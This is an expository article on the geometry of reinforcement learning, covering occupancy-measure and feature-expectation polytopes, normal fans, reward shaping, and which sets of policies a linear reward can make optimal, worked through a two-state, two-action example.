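# Feature-expectation polytopes and the policies that linear rewards can make optimal

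## Policies, features and discounted totals

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each moment of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Reward functions are hard to write from scratch, so designers often start with a fixed list of measurable quantities, called features, and decide only how much weight to give each one. A reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features is called a linear reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) chose the features for a simulated car on a highway and used an algorithm to work out the weights from demonstrations of driving. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One set of weights, for careful driving, was negative for collisions and for leaving the road,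 and positive for the lanes, with the largest weight on the right-hand lane.

A designer who can set only the weights usually cannot produce every behaviour through optimisation. Some behaviours are never optimal except under weights that give every behaviour the same total, as happens when all the weights are zero. Which behaviours these are depends on the features and the environment, and can be described geometrically. Each behaviour has a position in a space with one axis per feature, and the positions together fill a solid with flat sides. Maximising a linear reward means finding the point of the solid that is furthest in the direction set by the weights, which is usually a corner.

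### The decision process

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The state and action sets are finite unless stated otherwise. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include the reward in the MDP. Abbeel and Ng also use a version without the reward, which is more convenient when the environment is fixed and the reward varies.

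A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

A small example has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions in each, "stay" and "move". Staying always keeps the agent in its current state, and moving always takes it to the other. The agent starts in either state with probability one half, and γ = 0.5. The four deterministic policies have two-letter names, which give the action in state 1 and then the action in state 2. Under SM, for instance, the agent stays when it is in state 1 and moves when it is in state 2.

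Discounting gives later steps less weight. The first step has weight 1, the next γ, the one after that γ², and these weights add up to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so an agent that runs forever has a total discounted time of 2.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the account of where that time goes. For each state s and action a it gives the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a in s:

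d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

Under SM, an agent that starts in state 1 always stays there, which puts 2 units on the pair (1, stay). An agent that starts in state 2 moves at once, which puts 1 unit on (2, move), and then stays in state 1 from the second step on, which puts 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1 on (1, stay). Averaging over the two starts gives 1.5 for (1, stay), 0.5 for (2, move) and 0 for the other two pairs. The entries sum to 2, as they must. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) instead counts states only and multiplies by 1−γ, which turns the entries into probabilities. Without that factor, the entries are in units of discounted steps.

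### Why only the feature totals matter

A feature is a function φᵢ(s, a) that gives a number for each state and action. Abbeel and Ng define their features on states alone but remark that features of state and action cause no extra difficulty, and the example will need one of those. With k features and a weight vector w = (w₁, …, wₖ), the linear reward is

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a).

The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the features under it. If d is the policy's occupancy measure, the total for feature i is μᵢ(π) = Σ d(s, a) φᵢ(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs. The k totals form the vector μ(π). Other papers call them feature counts or successor features.

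The return of a policy is its expected discounted total reward. Each visit to a pair (s, a) earns R(s, a), so

return of π = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)
= Σ d(s, a) [w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)]
= w₁μ₁(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π)
= w·μ(π).

The only real step is the third line, which groups the terms by weight. This works because the weights do not change over time.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales every return equally, so only the direction of w affects the ranking of policies. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return under every weight vector, even if they behave differently. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example with a corridor of five cells and a learner whose only feature is presence in the middle cell. One policy goes to the right-hand end and hovers there,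 and its mirror image does the same on the left. The true reward rises from left to right, which makes the first policy optimal. But both policies have the same expectation for the learner's single feature, so no weight on that feature can rank one above the other.

Weights are trivial if every policy earns the same return under them. The zero vector is always trivial, but nonzero weights can be too. Five of the features in Abbeel and Ng's simulator record which of five positions across the road the car occupies (three lanes, plus off the road on either side), so exactly one of the five equals 1 at any moment. Giving all five the same weight and every other feature zero makes the reward constant, so these weights are trivial.

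### Where the set-up comes from

Researchers arrived at linear rewards over fixed features while working on inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Arora and Doshi credit Russell (1998) with introducing the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) then treated it mathematically in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. For large state spaces, where a separate reward for every state is unmanageable, they used linear combinations of features instead.

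The Gradient's *Learning from humans* restates their condition for the case of a finite MDP with one reward per state. Write R for the list of rewards, Pₐ for the table of transition probabilities under action a, and relabel the actions so that the policy in question takes a₁ everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The product (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R is the list of the policy's returns from each starting state. So the inequality requires the next states under a₁ to be worth at least as much, on average, as those under any other action. These inequalities are linear in R. If two reward functions satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either.

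R = 0 satisfies them too, for any policy whatever. Ng and Russell's name for the trouble is degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal, and some members of the set are worthless as explanations. Their remedy was to prefer rewards that set the observed policy as far as possible above its rivals, which they could find by linear programming. (Who saw the problem first depends on whom one asks. Arora and Doshi name Ng and Russell; Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Russell's 1998 abstract.)

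Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do nearly as well as an expert without finding the expert's true reward. They were motivated by talking to engineers who tweaked reward weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. In their setup, an expert demonstrates the task, and the expert's reward is linear in known features, with unknown weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1. If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations μ lie within distance ε of the expert's, then w·μ differs by at most ε between the two policies for every such w.

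The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. At each step, it picks the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops once the margin is ε or less. Every policy after the first is therefore optimal for some weights. With k features, a random choice among at most k + 1 of these policies can match the expert, even if no single one does. In the driving experiment, one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible, and the learned policy appeared to reproduce the style in every case. For careful driving, the demonstrator spent 0.598 of the time in the right-hand lane and the learned policy spent 0.604.

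Both papers fix the behaviour and look for reward weights that explain it. The reverse problem is to fix the features, let the weights take every possible value, and find the policies that some non-trivial linear reward makes optimal.

### Four policies as four points

The two-state example has two features. The first equals 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so its discounted total, x, is the discounted time spent in state 1. The second equals 1 for "move" and 0 for "stay", so its discounted total, y, is the discounted number of moves. Each policy has a point (x, y), the average of its totals from the two starting states.

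| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Average (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| SM | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| MS | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| MM | (4/3, 2) | (2/3, 2) | (1, 2) |

Under SS the agent never leaves its starting state, so its discounted time in state 1 is 2 if it starts there and 0 otherwise. The row for SM repeats the sums above. MS swaps the actions SM takes in the two states, so an agent that starts in state 1 spends one step there, moves once and never returns. Under MM the agent moves at every step, so y = 2 from either start. It is in state 1 at every second step, which gives a discounted time there of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 if it starts in state 1 and half of that if it starts in state 2.

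SS is at (1, 0). SM is half a unit up and half a unit to the right of SS, and MS is half a unit up and half a unit to the left. MM is far above SS, on the same vertical line. Joining SS, SM, MM and MS in that order, then returning to SS, draws a kite with its short end at the bottom and its long end at the top.

A convex combination of points is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. These weights are unrelated to the reward weights w. The convex combinations of two points form the straight segment between them. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations. For points in the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them, including the boundary. The hull of the four policies is the filled-in kite. It is a polytope, which is the convex hull of finitely many points in any number of dimensions.

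A vertex is a point of the polytope that is not a mixture of other points in it. Equivalently, it is the only point in the polytope that maximises some linear function. All four corners of the kite are vertices. The weights (0, −1) reward the agent for not moving, and only SS, the lowest point, maximises that reward. The weights (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) are maximised only by SM, MS and MM respectively.

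A face is the set of all maximisers of some linear function, and it can contain more than one point. With weights (1, −1), the returns of SS, SM, MS and MM are 1, 1, 0 and −1. SS and SM tie for the maximum, as does every point on the segment between them, so that edge is a face. With zero weights every point ties, so the whole kite is also a face. The normal cone of a point is the set of weight vectors that make that point a maximiser.

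An agent can carry out a mixture of two policies by flipping a coin once, before the first step, and following the chosen policy from then on, as Abbeel and Ng describe. With a fair coin, mixing SM and MS yields the average of their points, (1, 0.5). If the agent instead flips at every step, it moves with probability one half in each state, so it spends half its time in state 1 and makes half of its possible moves, which yields (1, 1).

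An ordinary policy can also reach (1, 0.5) without a coin flip before the start, by moving with probability one quarter in both states. Eysenbach and colleagues state the general result, for occupancy measures over states only, that any mixture of achievable measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. No policy, however it randomises, gives a point outside the kite, because every occupancy measure satisfies linear constraints called the flow equations.

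## The polytope of achievable occupancy measures

### The flow equations

Let p₀(s) be the probability that the agent starts in state s, and let P(s | s′, a′) be the probability that s comes next when the agent takes action a′ in state s′. An occupancy measure d has no negative entries, and for every state s it satisfies

Σₐ d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all state-action pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the discounted time the agent spends in s. The right side splits that time by how the agent came to be there. Either it started in s, or it arrived from some pair (s′, a′) one step earlier, and the extra step costs a factor of γ.

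There is one equation for each state. In the two-state example they are

d(1, stay) + d(1, move) = 0.5 + 0.5 [d(1, stay) + d(2, move)]
d(2, stay) + d(2, move) = 0.5 + 0.5 [d(2, stay) + d(1, move)],

and the four deterministic policies have these occupancy measures:

| Policy | (1, stay) | (1, move) | (2, stay) | (2, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SM | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MS | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
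| MM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For SM, the first equation is 1.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 and the second is 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0. Adding the equations for all states gives total = 1 + γ × total, so the entries of any solution sum to 1/(1−γ) without a separate constraint.

To derive the equations, we split the discounted time in s into the first step, which contributes p₀(s), and all later steps. For each later step t, we write the probability of being in s as a sum over the state-action pairs the agent could have been at in step t − 1. Taking one factor of γ outside the sum leaves the occupancy measure of those pairs. The derivation doesn't assume that the agent acts on its current state alone, so the equations also hold for an agent that remembers its whole past, changes its policy over time or picks a policy at random before it starts.

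### From an occupancy measure back to a policy

The converse holds too: every non-negative solution of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of an ordinary policy, one that looks only at the current state. To find the policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′).

If the total for a state is zero, any action probabilities will do there.

It remains to check that this policy really has the occupancy measure d. Write n(s) for the total in state s and P_π(s | s′) for the probability of going from s′ to s under π. The flow equations become

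n(s) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P_π(s | s′) n(s′).

These equations have only one solution. The difference between two solutions would satisfy the same equations with p₀ removed, so the sum of its absolute values would be at most γ times that same sum. Since γ < 1, the difference must be zero. The state totals of π's occupancy measure also solve the equations, so they must equal n(s). Both d and π's occupancy measure divide each n(s) among the actions in the proportions π(a | s), so they are equal.

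The achievable occupancy measures are therefore exactly the non-negative solutions of finitely many linear equations. The set is also bounded, which makes it a polytope. Dressler, Garrote-López and colleagues (2022), in *Algebraic Optimization of Sequential Decision Problems*, call this a classic result and credit it to Derman (1970). Like Eysenbach and colleagues, they multiply by 1−γ, which does not affect the division. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the measures unnormalised but print the division formula with an extra factor of 1−γ. That must be a slip, since the action probabilities in each state would then sum to 1−γ. (With infinitely many states the set need not be a polytope, though *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes its faces for one class of models.)

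Memory therefore adds no points to the polytope. An agent with memory satisfies the flow equations, and every solution of those equations has an ordinary policy that matches it. For the agent that flips a fair coin between SM and MS, averaging the two rows of the table gives 0.75 for each "stay" entry and 0.25 for each "move" entry, and the division gives the policy that moves with probability one quarter. The coin-flipping agent moves at most once, while the ordinary policy keeps moving from time to time forever, but both have the same return under every reward on states and actions.

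### Deterministic policies are the vertices

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof that the vertices of the occupancy polytope are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Take a deterministic policy with occupancy measure d, and suppose that d is a mixture of two achievable measures d₁ and d₂. Since neither d₁ nor d₂ has negative entries, both must be zero wherever d is zero. So both put all their weight on the actions the policy takes. Their state totals then solve the same equations, which have only one solution, so d₁ and d₂ both equal d. Therefore d is not a mixture of other achievable measures, which makes it a vertex.

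Conversely, every vertex is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Each vertex is the only maximiser of some linear function of d, and such a function is a reward, with one number per state-action pair. Every reward in a finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, and that policy's occupancy measure must be the vertex because no other point attains the maximum.

This second half relies on a theorem about optimal policies, but we can avoid the theorem by counting zeros, at least when every policy visits every state. At a vertex in a space with |S||A| coordinates, |S||A| independent constraints must hold with equality. The flow equations supply |S| of them, so at least |S|(|A|−1) entries must be zero. That leaves at most |S| positive entries, and each state must have at least one, so each state has exactly one action with a positive entry. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost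 Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same count for long-run average costs instead of discounted totals. In that setting, any one of the flow equations follows from the rest, and the requirement that the entries sum to 1 supplies the missing constraint.

The word "flow" is almost literal when actions have deterministic outcomes and the process ends after a fixed number of steps. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, models such problems as layered graphs, with one layer per time step. A randomising agent sends one unit of flow from the starting node to the last layer, splitting it along the way. Any such flow is a mixture of flows along single paths, and a deterministic policy follows a single path.

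If every policy visits every state, an edge joins any two deterministic policies that differ in just one state. In the kite, edges join both SS and MM to SM and MS. The diagonals join the pairs that differ in both states, SS with MM and SM with MS. Dressler and colleagues draw an example with three states and two actions, in which the polytope is a somewhat distorted cube.

### Policies that share a vertex

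Deterministic policies and vertices do not match one-to-one if some policies never reach certain states. Suppose the agent in the example always starts in state 1. Then SS and SM both stay there forever, so their choices in state 2 make no difference. Both have 2 units on (1, stay) and none elsewhere. The totals (x, y) are now (2, 0) for SS and SM, (1, 1) for MS and (4/3, 2) for MM, so the kite becomes a triangle, with four deterministic policies sharing three vertices.

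A positive starting probability in every state rules this out, since every policy then visits every state. With a finite horizon, this condition is not enough, because a policy may use a different rule at each time step and may not reach every state at every step. In *Linear Programming for Finite-Horizon Vector-Valued Markov Decision Processes*, Mifrani and Noll (2025) use a separate set of entries for each time step. They treat two policies as equivalent if they differ only at state-time pairs that they do not reach, and prove that the vertices correspond one-to-one to the deterministic policies up to this equivalence.

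If there are k_s actions in state s, a process with m decisions has (∏ k_s)^m deterministic policies. Mifrani and Noll show that this equals the number of vertices if every policy reaches every state at every step, and is otherwise an upper bound. They also show that some policy misses state s at a given step if, one step earlier, every state has an action that never leads to s. The two-state example meets this condition, because the agent can avoid state 1 by moving out of it or by staying in state 2.

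With two decisions, the example has 4² = 16 deterministic policies. If the first rule is SS or MM, the agent may be in either state at the second decision, so all four second rules give different occupancy measures. If the first rule is SM, the agent is always in state 1 at the second decision, so only the second rule's action in state 1 matters. The same goes for MS and state 2. The polytope therefore has 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 vertices.

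Shared vertices also matter to linear-programming software. The standard simplex method describes a vertex by listing as many entries as there are equations, setting all the others to zero and solving for the listed ones. Mifrani and Noll call the result degenerate if a listed entry also comes out as zero (Ng and Russell use the word in an unrelated sense). The same vertex can then have several lists, and the method needs extra rules to avoid cycling among them. The triangle has two equations, so each list has two entries. The vertex that SS and SM share has three lists. The list (1, stay), (2, stay) corresponds to SS, and (1, stay), (2, move) corresponds to SM. The third, (1, stay), (1, move), matches no deterministic policy because it names two actions for state 1 and none for state 2. Mifrani and Noll prove that degeneracy cannot occur when every policy reaches every state at every step.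 When it does occur, they show that lists like the third never produce a new vertex, because each vertex also has a list with one action per state.

### The dimension

Occupancy measures have |S||A| entries, but the polytope has only |S|(|A|−1) dimensions if every state is reachable under some policy. The flow equations are independent, so they remove |S| dimensions. No others are lost, because a policy that takes every action with positive probability has an occupancy measure with only positive entries, which can shift a little in any direction the equations allow. A state that no policy can reach contributes no dimensions. The total equals the number of free probabilities in a policy, which has |A|−1 in each state.

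The triangle is still two-dimensional even though SS never reaches state 2, because other policies reach it. Karwowski and colleagues plot training runs for an MDP with two states and two actions, and their plot is two-dimensional for the same reason.

In the running example, the two features, time in state 1 (x) and number of moves (y), determine all four entries of an occupancy measure. For example, d(1, move) = (y − x + 1)/2 and d(2, move) = (x + y − 1)/2. The kite is therefore the occupancy polytope in different coordinates, and each of its sides is the set of points where one of the four entries is zero. In larger problems, a short list of features usually loses information. With ten states and four actions, the occupancy polytope has 30 dimensions, and five features map it to a feature polytope with at most five dimensions.

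### Which sets of policies a reward can make optimal

Suppose the designer can choose a separate reward for every state-action pair. This is a linear reward with |S||A| features, each equal to 1 at one pair and 0 elsewhere, so the feature expectations are the occupancy measure. Every deterministic policy is then optimal for the reward that gives 0 to the actions it takes and −1 to all others. Under this reward, the return of any policy is minus the discounted number of times it departs from the chosen one. For example, the designer can make MM optimal by giving −1 to each "stay" and 0 to every other action. The return is then 0 for MM, −1.5 for SM and MS, and −2 for SS.

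The same construction works for sets of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* which sets are exactly the optimal policies for some reward. Each state s must have a non-empty list of allowed actions o(s), and the set must contain exactly the policies that only take allowed actions. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes such a set optimal. Conversely, for any reward, the allowed actions in a state are those with the highest expected return when the agent continues optimally afterwards.

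Skalse and Abate define a policy as optimal if it has the highest average return over the starting distribution. Under this definition, their result requires every policy to visit every state. In the triangle example, the weights (−1, −1) give a reward of −1 for each step in state 1 and −1 for each move. SS, SM and MS are optimal with a return of −2, while MM has a return of −10/3. Any lists of allowed actions that permit the three optimal policies must include both actions in both states, so they also permit MM. The requirement is unnecessary if "optimal" means optimal from every state, including states the agent never visits.

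When every policy visits every state, the lists o(s) also describe the faces of the occupancy polytope. Banning an action sets its entry to zero, and each combination of bans that leaves at least one action per state gives a different face. In the example, each of the two states has three possible lists ("stay", "move" or both), so there are nine combinations, which give the four corners, the four sides and the whole kite.

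Some natural instructions therefore cannot be expressed even when the reward for each state-action pair can be chosen freely. Skalse and Abate's example is "always go in the same direction": if going left everywhere and going right everywhere are both optimal, so is every mixture of left and right. In the two-state example, any reward that makes both SS and MM optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so every policy is optimal. Similarly, no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. These limits come from rewarding single steps, not from a shortage of features.

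### Rewards that every policy earns equally

Some rewards that vary from pair to pair still give every policy the same return. To find them, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, multiply the flow equation for s by Ψ(s), and add up the results. After moving the last term to the left, this gives

Σ d(s, a) [Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)]] = Σ p₀(s) Ψ(s),

where E[Ψ(s′)] is the expected value of Ψ at the next state when the agent takes a in s. The left side is the return under the reward R(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)]. The right side is the average of Ψ over the starting states, and it does not depend on the policy.

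In the example, take Ψ = (1, 0), which means 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The rewards are 0.5 for staying in state 1, 1 for moving out of it, 0 for staying in state 2 and −0.5 for moving out of it. Using the occupancy measures in the table, the returns are

SS: 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.5
SM: 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5
MS: 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 = 0.5
MM: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5

Rewards of this form are best known from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. They proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the extra reward for going from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential. Setting Φ = −Ψ and averaging over next states gives the reward above. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) repeats the argument along a single run of the process, where the discounted extra rewards sum to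 −Φ at the starting state because all the other potentials cancel. The cancellation does not depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer can add shaping rewards without knowing them.

Shaping rewards can have a nonzero total around a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common claim that they must cancel, and the example here is a counterexample. Starting in state 1, moving out and back earns 1 and then −0.5, for a discounted total of 0.75. Staying put for two steps earns 0.5 each time, which gives the same discounted total. The round trip therefore has no advantage over staying put, which also ends in state 1.

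If every state is reachable, these are the only rewards that are constant over the polytope. A linear function is constant on the solutions of some linear equations only if it is a combination of those equations, and the numbers Ψ(s) are the coefficients of the combination. A reward that is the same everywhere, like the one produced by equal weights on the five road positions in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, corresponds to a Ψ that is the same in every state. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, but theirs concerns which extra rewards are safe whatever the transitions and original reward are. For a single known environment and reward, many other changes to the reward are harmless, because a strictly best policy stays best after any small enough change.

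The space of rewards therefore has |S||A| dimensions, of which |S| cannot affect the ranking of policies, and adding a shaping reward as a feature gives the designer no new rankings. Karwowski and colleagues remove these |S| dimensions by projection before they compare two rewards. The angle between the projected rewards is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the two-state example, the projection leaves two of the four dimensions, so a designer with the two features x and y can produce every ranking of policies that any reward on states and actions could.

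## Why a linear reward selects a vertex

### From occupancy measures to feature totals

The formula for feature expectations, μᵢ = Σ d(s, a) φᵢ(s, a), maps each occupancy measure d to a point with one coordinate per feature. The map is linear and can send many occupancy measures to the same point. The image of the occupancy polytope is the feature polytope, the set of all achievable feature expectations.

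The image of a polytope under a linear map is a polytope. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a one-sentence proof for policies that meet a set of safety constraints, and the proof also works without the constraints. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and every occupancy measure is a mixture of their occupancy measures. A linear map sends a mixture of points to the same mixture of their images. So every achievable μ is a mixture of the deterministic policies' feature expectations, and the set of all such mixtures is a polytope by definition.

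Different mixtures of policies can give the same point. Mixing half SM and half MS gives (1, 0.5), and so does mixing three quarters SS and one quarter MM. Ziegler (2013) notes in *Discrete Geometry I* that every polytope is the image of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their counterpart in another dimension). For the kite, the simplex is a tetrahedron with one corner per deterministic policy, and each of its points represents a mixture of the four.

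Each vertex of the feature polytope is the feature-expectation vector of at least one deterministic policy. Every point of the polytope is a mixture of the deterministic policies' vectors. But a vertex is not a mixture of other points, so every policy with positive weight in its mixture must have feature expectations equal to the vertex.

The converse fails, because a deterministic policy's feature expectations need not be at a vertex of the feature polytope. Yang gives an extreme example with a single feature. The agent's only first action leads to one of m states, reaching state i with probability 2^(i−1)/(2^m − 1). There the agent chooses between an action with feature value 0 and one with feature value 1. With m = 10 there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and their expected feature totals are equally spaced from 0 to 1. The feature polytope is the segment from 0 to 1, so only two of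 these policies reach its vertices. The other 1,022 have occupancy measures at vertices of the occupancy polytope, but their feature expectations are in the interior of the segment.

### The best policies form a face

Fix a weight vector w. Let μ₁, …, μ_N be the feature expectations of the deterministic policies, and let M be the highest of their returns w·μⱼ. Any policy's feature expectations are a mixture Σ λⱼμⱼ, so its return is

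w·(Σ λⱼμⱼ) = Σ λⱼ(w·μⱼ) ≤ M.

The sum is an average of numbers that are at most M, so it equals M only if every policy with a positive share λⱼ has a return of M. The optimal points are therefore exactly the mixtures of the best deterministic policies' points. Ziegler uses this calculation to prove that every face of a polytope is itself a polytope.

With weights (3, 1), for example, the returns of SS, SM, MS and MM are 3, 5, 2 and 5, so the optimal face is the edge from SM to MM. A mixture of one-tenth SS and nine-tenths any point on that edge has a return of 4.8.

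Ties like this are rare, so for almost all weights the optimal face is a single vertex. Two different points u and v have the same return only if w·(u − v) = 0, which confines w to a hyperplane through the origin (a line, if there are two features). A finite set of points has finitely many pairs, so the weights that produce ties lie on finitely many hyperplanes, which together have zero volume. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies this argument to a polytope built from policies' returns from each starting state.

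Each of the kite's six pairs of corners ties along a line of weight vectors through the origin. The origin splits these lines into twelve half-lines, and only four of them, one for each side of the kite, give a tie for the maximum. When w₁ = 0, for instance, SM and MS tie, but either SS or MM scores higher. A randomly drawn weight vector has probability zero of falling on one of the four half-lines. Designers tend to choose round numbers, though, and the weights (1, −1) fall exactly on the half-line where SS and SM tie.

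For every vertex of a feature polytope, some weights make that vertex the only maximiser. The textbook chapter *Polytopes* includes a proof of the more general result that every proper face of a polytope is the set of maximisers of some linear function. This can fail for convex sets with curved sides. In a stadium shape, a rectangle with a half-disc at each end, the point where a straight side meets an arc is not a mixture of other points. But any non-trivial linear function that is highest there is equally high along the whole straight side, so no reward selects that point alone.

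Many policies can be optimal even when only one vertex is. The fibre over a point is the set of policies whose feature expectations equal that point. Suppose the only feature in the two-state example is the discounted number of moves out of state 1. The total is 0 for SS and SM, 0.5 for MS and 1 for MM. A weight of −1 selects the vertex at 0, and the fibre over it contains every policy that always stays in state 1, whatever it does in state 2. All of these policies are optimal, so the one the optimiser returns depends on how the software breaks ties. They stay tied however the weights change, whereas almost any small change in the weights breaks a tie along an edge.

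The policies in the fibre over a vertex are exactly the maximisers of one linear reward, so their occupancy measures form a face of the occupancy polytope. The occupancy measures over other points may not form a face. For example, if the only feature is the number of moves, SM and MS both have a total of 0.5, and the occupancy measures with that total form the horizontal diagonal of the kite, which is not a face.

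### Normal cones and the normal fan

To find the normal cone of a vertex, compare its return with that of every other vertex. For SS, the three comparisons are

with SM: w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0
with MS: w₂ ≤ w₁
with MM: w₂ ≤ 0.

The inequality for MM follows from the other two. Together they make SS optimal exactly when w₂ ≤ −|w₁|. The same procedure gives the other three cones:

| Policy | Optimal exactly when |
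|---|---|
| SS | w₂ ≤ −\|w₁\| |
| SM | w₁ ≥ 0 and −w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ w₁/3 |
| MS | w₁ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ −w₁/3 |
| MM | w₂ ≥ \|w₁\|/3 |

We can derive the boundaries by setting w₁ = 3, so that each step in state 1 earns 3. An agent in state 2 that moves and then stays spends a discounted total of 1 step in state 1, which earns 3. Moving is therefore worthwhile unless the penalty for a move exceeds 3, so the boundary between SS and SM is at w₂ = −3. An agent in state 1 that leaves and comes straight back makes a discounted total of 1.5 moves and loses half a step in state 1, which would have earned 1.5. The round trip increases the discounted reward if 1.5w₂ > 1.5, so the boundary between SM and MM is at w₂ = 1.

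The normal cones of all the faces form the normal fan, which covers all of weight space. The kite's fan has four wedges for the corners, four half-lines for the sides and the zero vector for the whole kite. The half-lines run in the directions (1, −1), (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (−1, −1). The wedges differ in width, so some policies are optimal for a larger share of weights than others. With k features, the cone of a j-dimensional face has k − j dimensions. The cone of the whole polytope consists of the trivial weights. If a combination of features has the same total under every policy, as with the five road positions in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the trivial weights include a line, and every other cone contains that line.

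Weights in the interior of a wedge make only one vertex optimal, while weights on its boundary make a larger face optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses this distinction when recovering a reward from behaviour. A reward on the boundary of the expert's cone makes both the expert and other behaviour optimal, so an agent trained on it may learn the other behaviour instead. With a reward from the cone's relative interior (the cone without its boundary), only the smallest face containing the expert is optimal.

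The fan also shows which changes in the weights change the optimal policy. In the two-state example, moving from (3, 0) to (300, −200) leaves SM optimal, while the far smaller move from (3, 0.9) to (3, 1.1) replaces it with MM. Hidajat (2026), in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, studies agents whose losses change from round to round, and defines the price of a change as the least an agent can lose by keeping to the old optimal face. The first change has a price of zero because SM stays optimal. After the second, SM has a return of 5.05 and MM has 5.2, so the price is 0.15.

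In one of Hidajat's simulations, an agent kept the previous round's optimal choice while the losses moved inside one cone. The losses changed by an average total of about 2,600, but the agent lost almost nothing. Hidajat designed the simulation to show this effect, using a single state and a fixed environment. If the transition probabilities also changed, the polytope would change shape.

### Which policies can be optimal together

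The deterministic policies that are optimal for a given w are those whose points lie on one face. On the kite, only nine of the fifteen non-empty sets of deterministic policies are the full set of optimal policies for some w. Skalse and Abate's lists of allowed actions produce the same nine. The other six are the four sets of three policies and the two pairs at opposite corners.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a pair of opposite corners as their main example of a task that no reward can express. They call it an XOR ("exclusive or") task because the agent must take a given action in exactly one of two states. In the running example, the acceptable policies are SM and MS, which each stay in exactly one state. The designer wants both to be optimal and every other deterministic policy to be worse.

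This task asks for a diagonal of the kite, and a diagonal is not a face. The diagonals cross at (1, 0.5), the point that is half SM and half MS but also three quarters SS and one quarter MM. If SM and MS both have the maximum return M, the crossing point has return M too, so

¾ × (return of SS) + ¼ × (return of MM) = M.

Neither return can exceed M, so both must equal it, and all four policies are optimal. Adding features would not help, because the kite is already the occupancy polytope in other coordinates. Abel and colleagues explain the failure by noting that whether an action is optimal in one state cannot depend on which of several optimal actions the agent takes in the other.

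They also state that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor makes the task possible. That is correct, but the argument changes slightly if some policy never reaches a state. In the triangle example, SM and MS can both be optimal when MM is not, but SS is then optimal too because it shares a vertex with SM.

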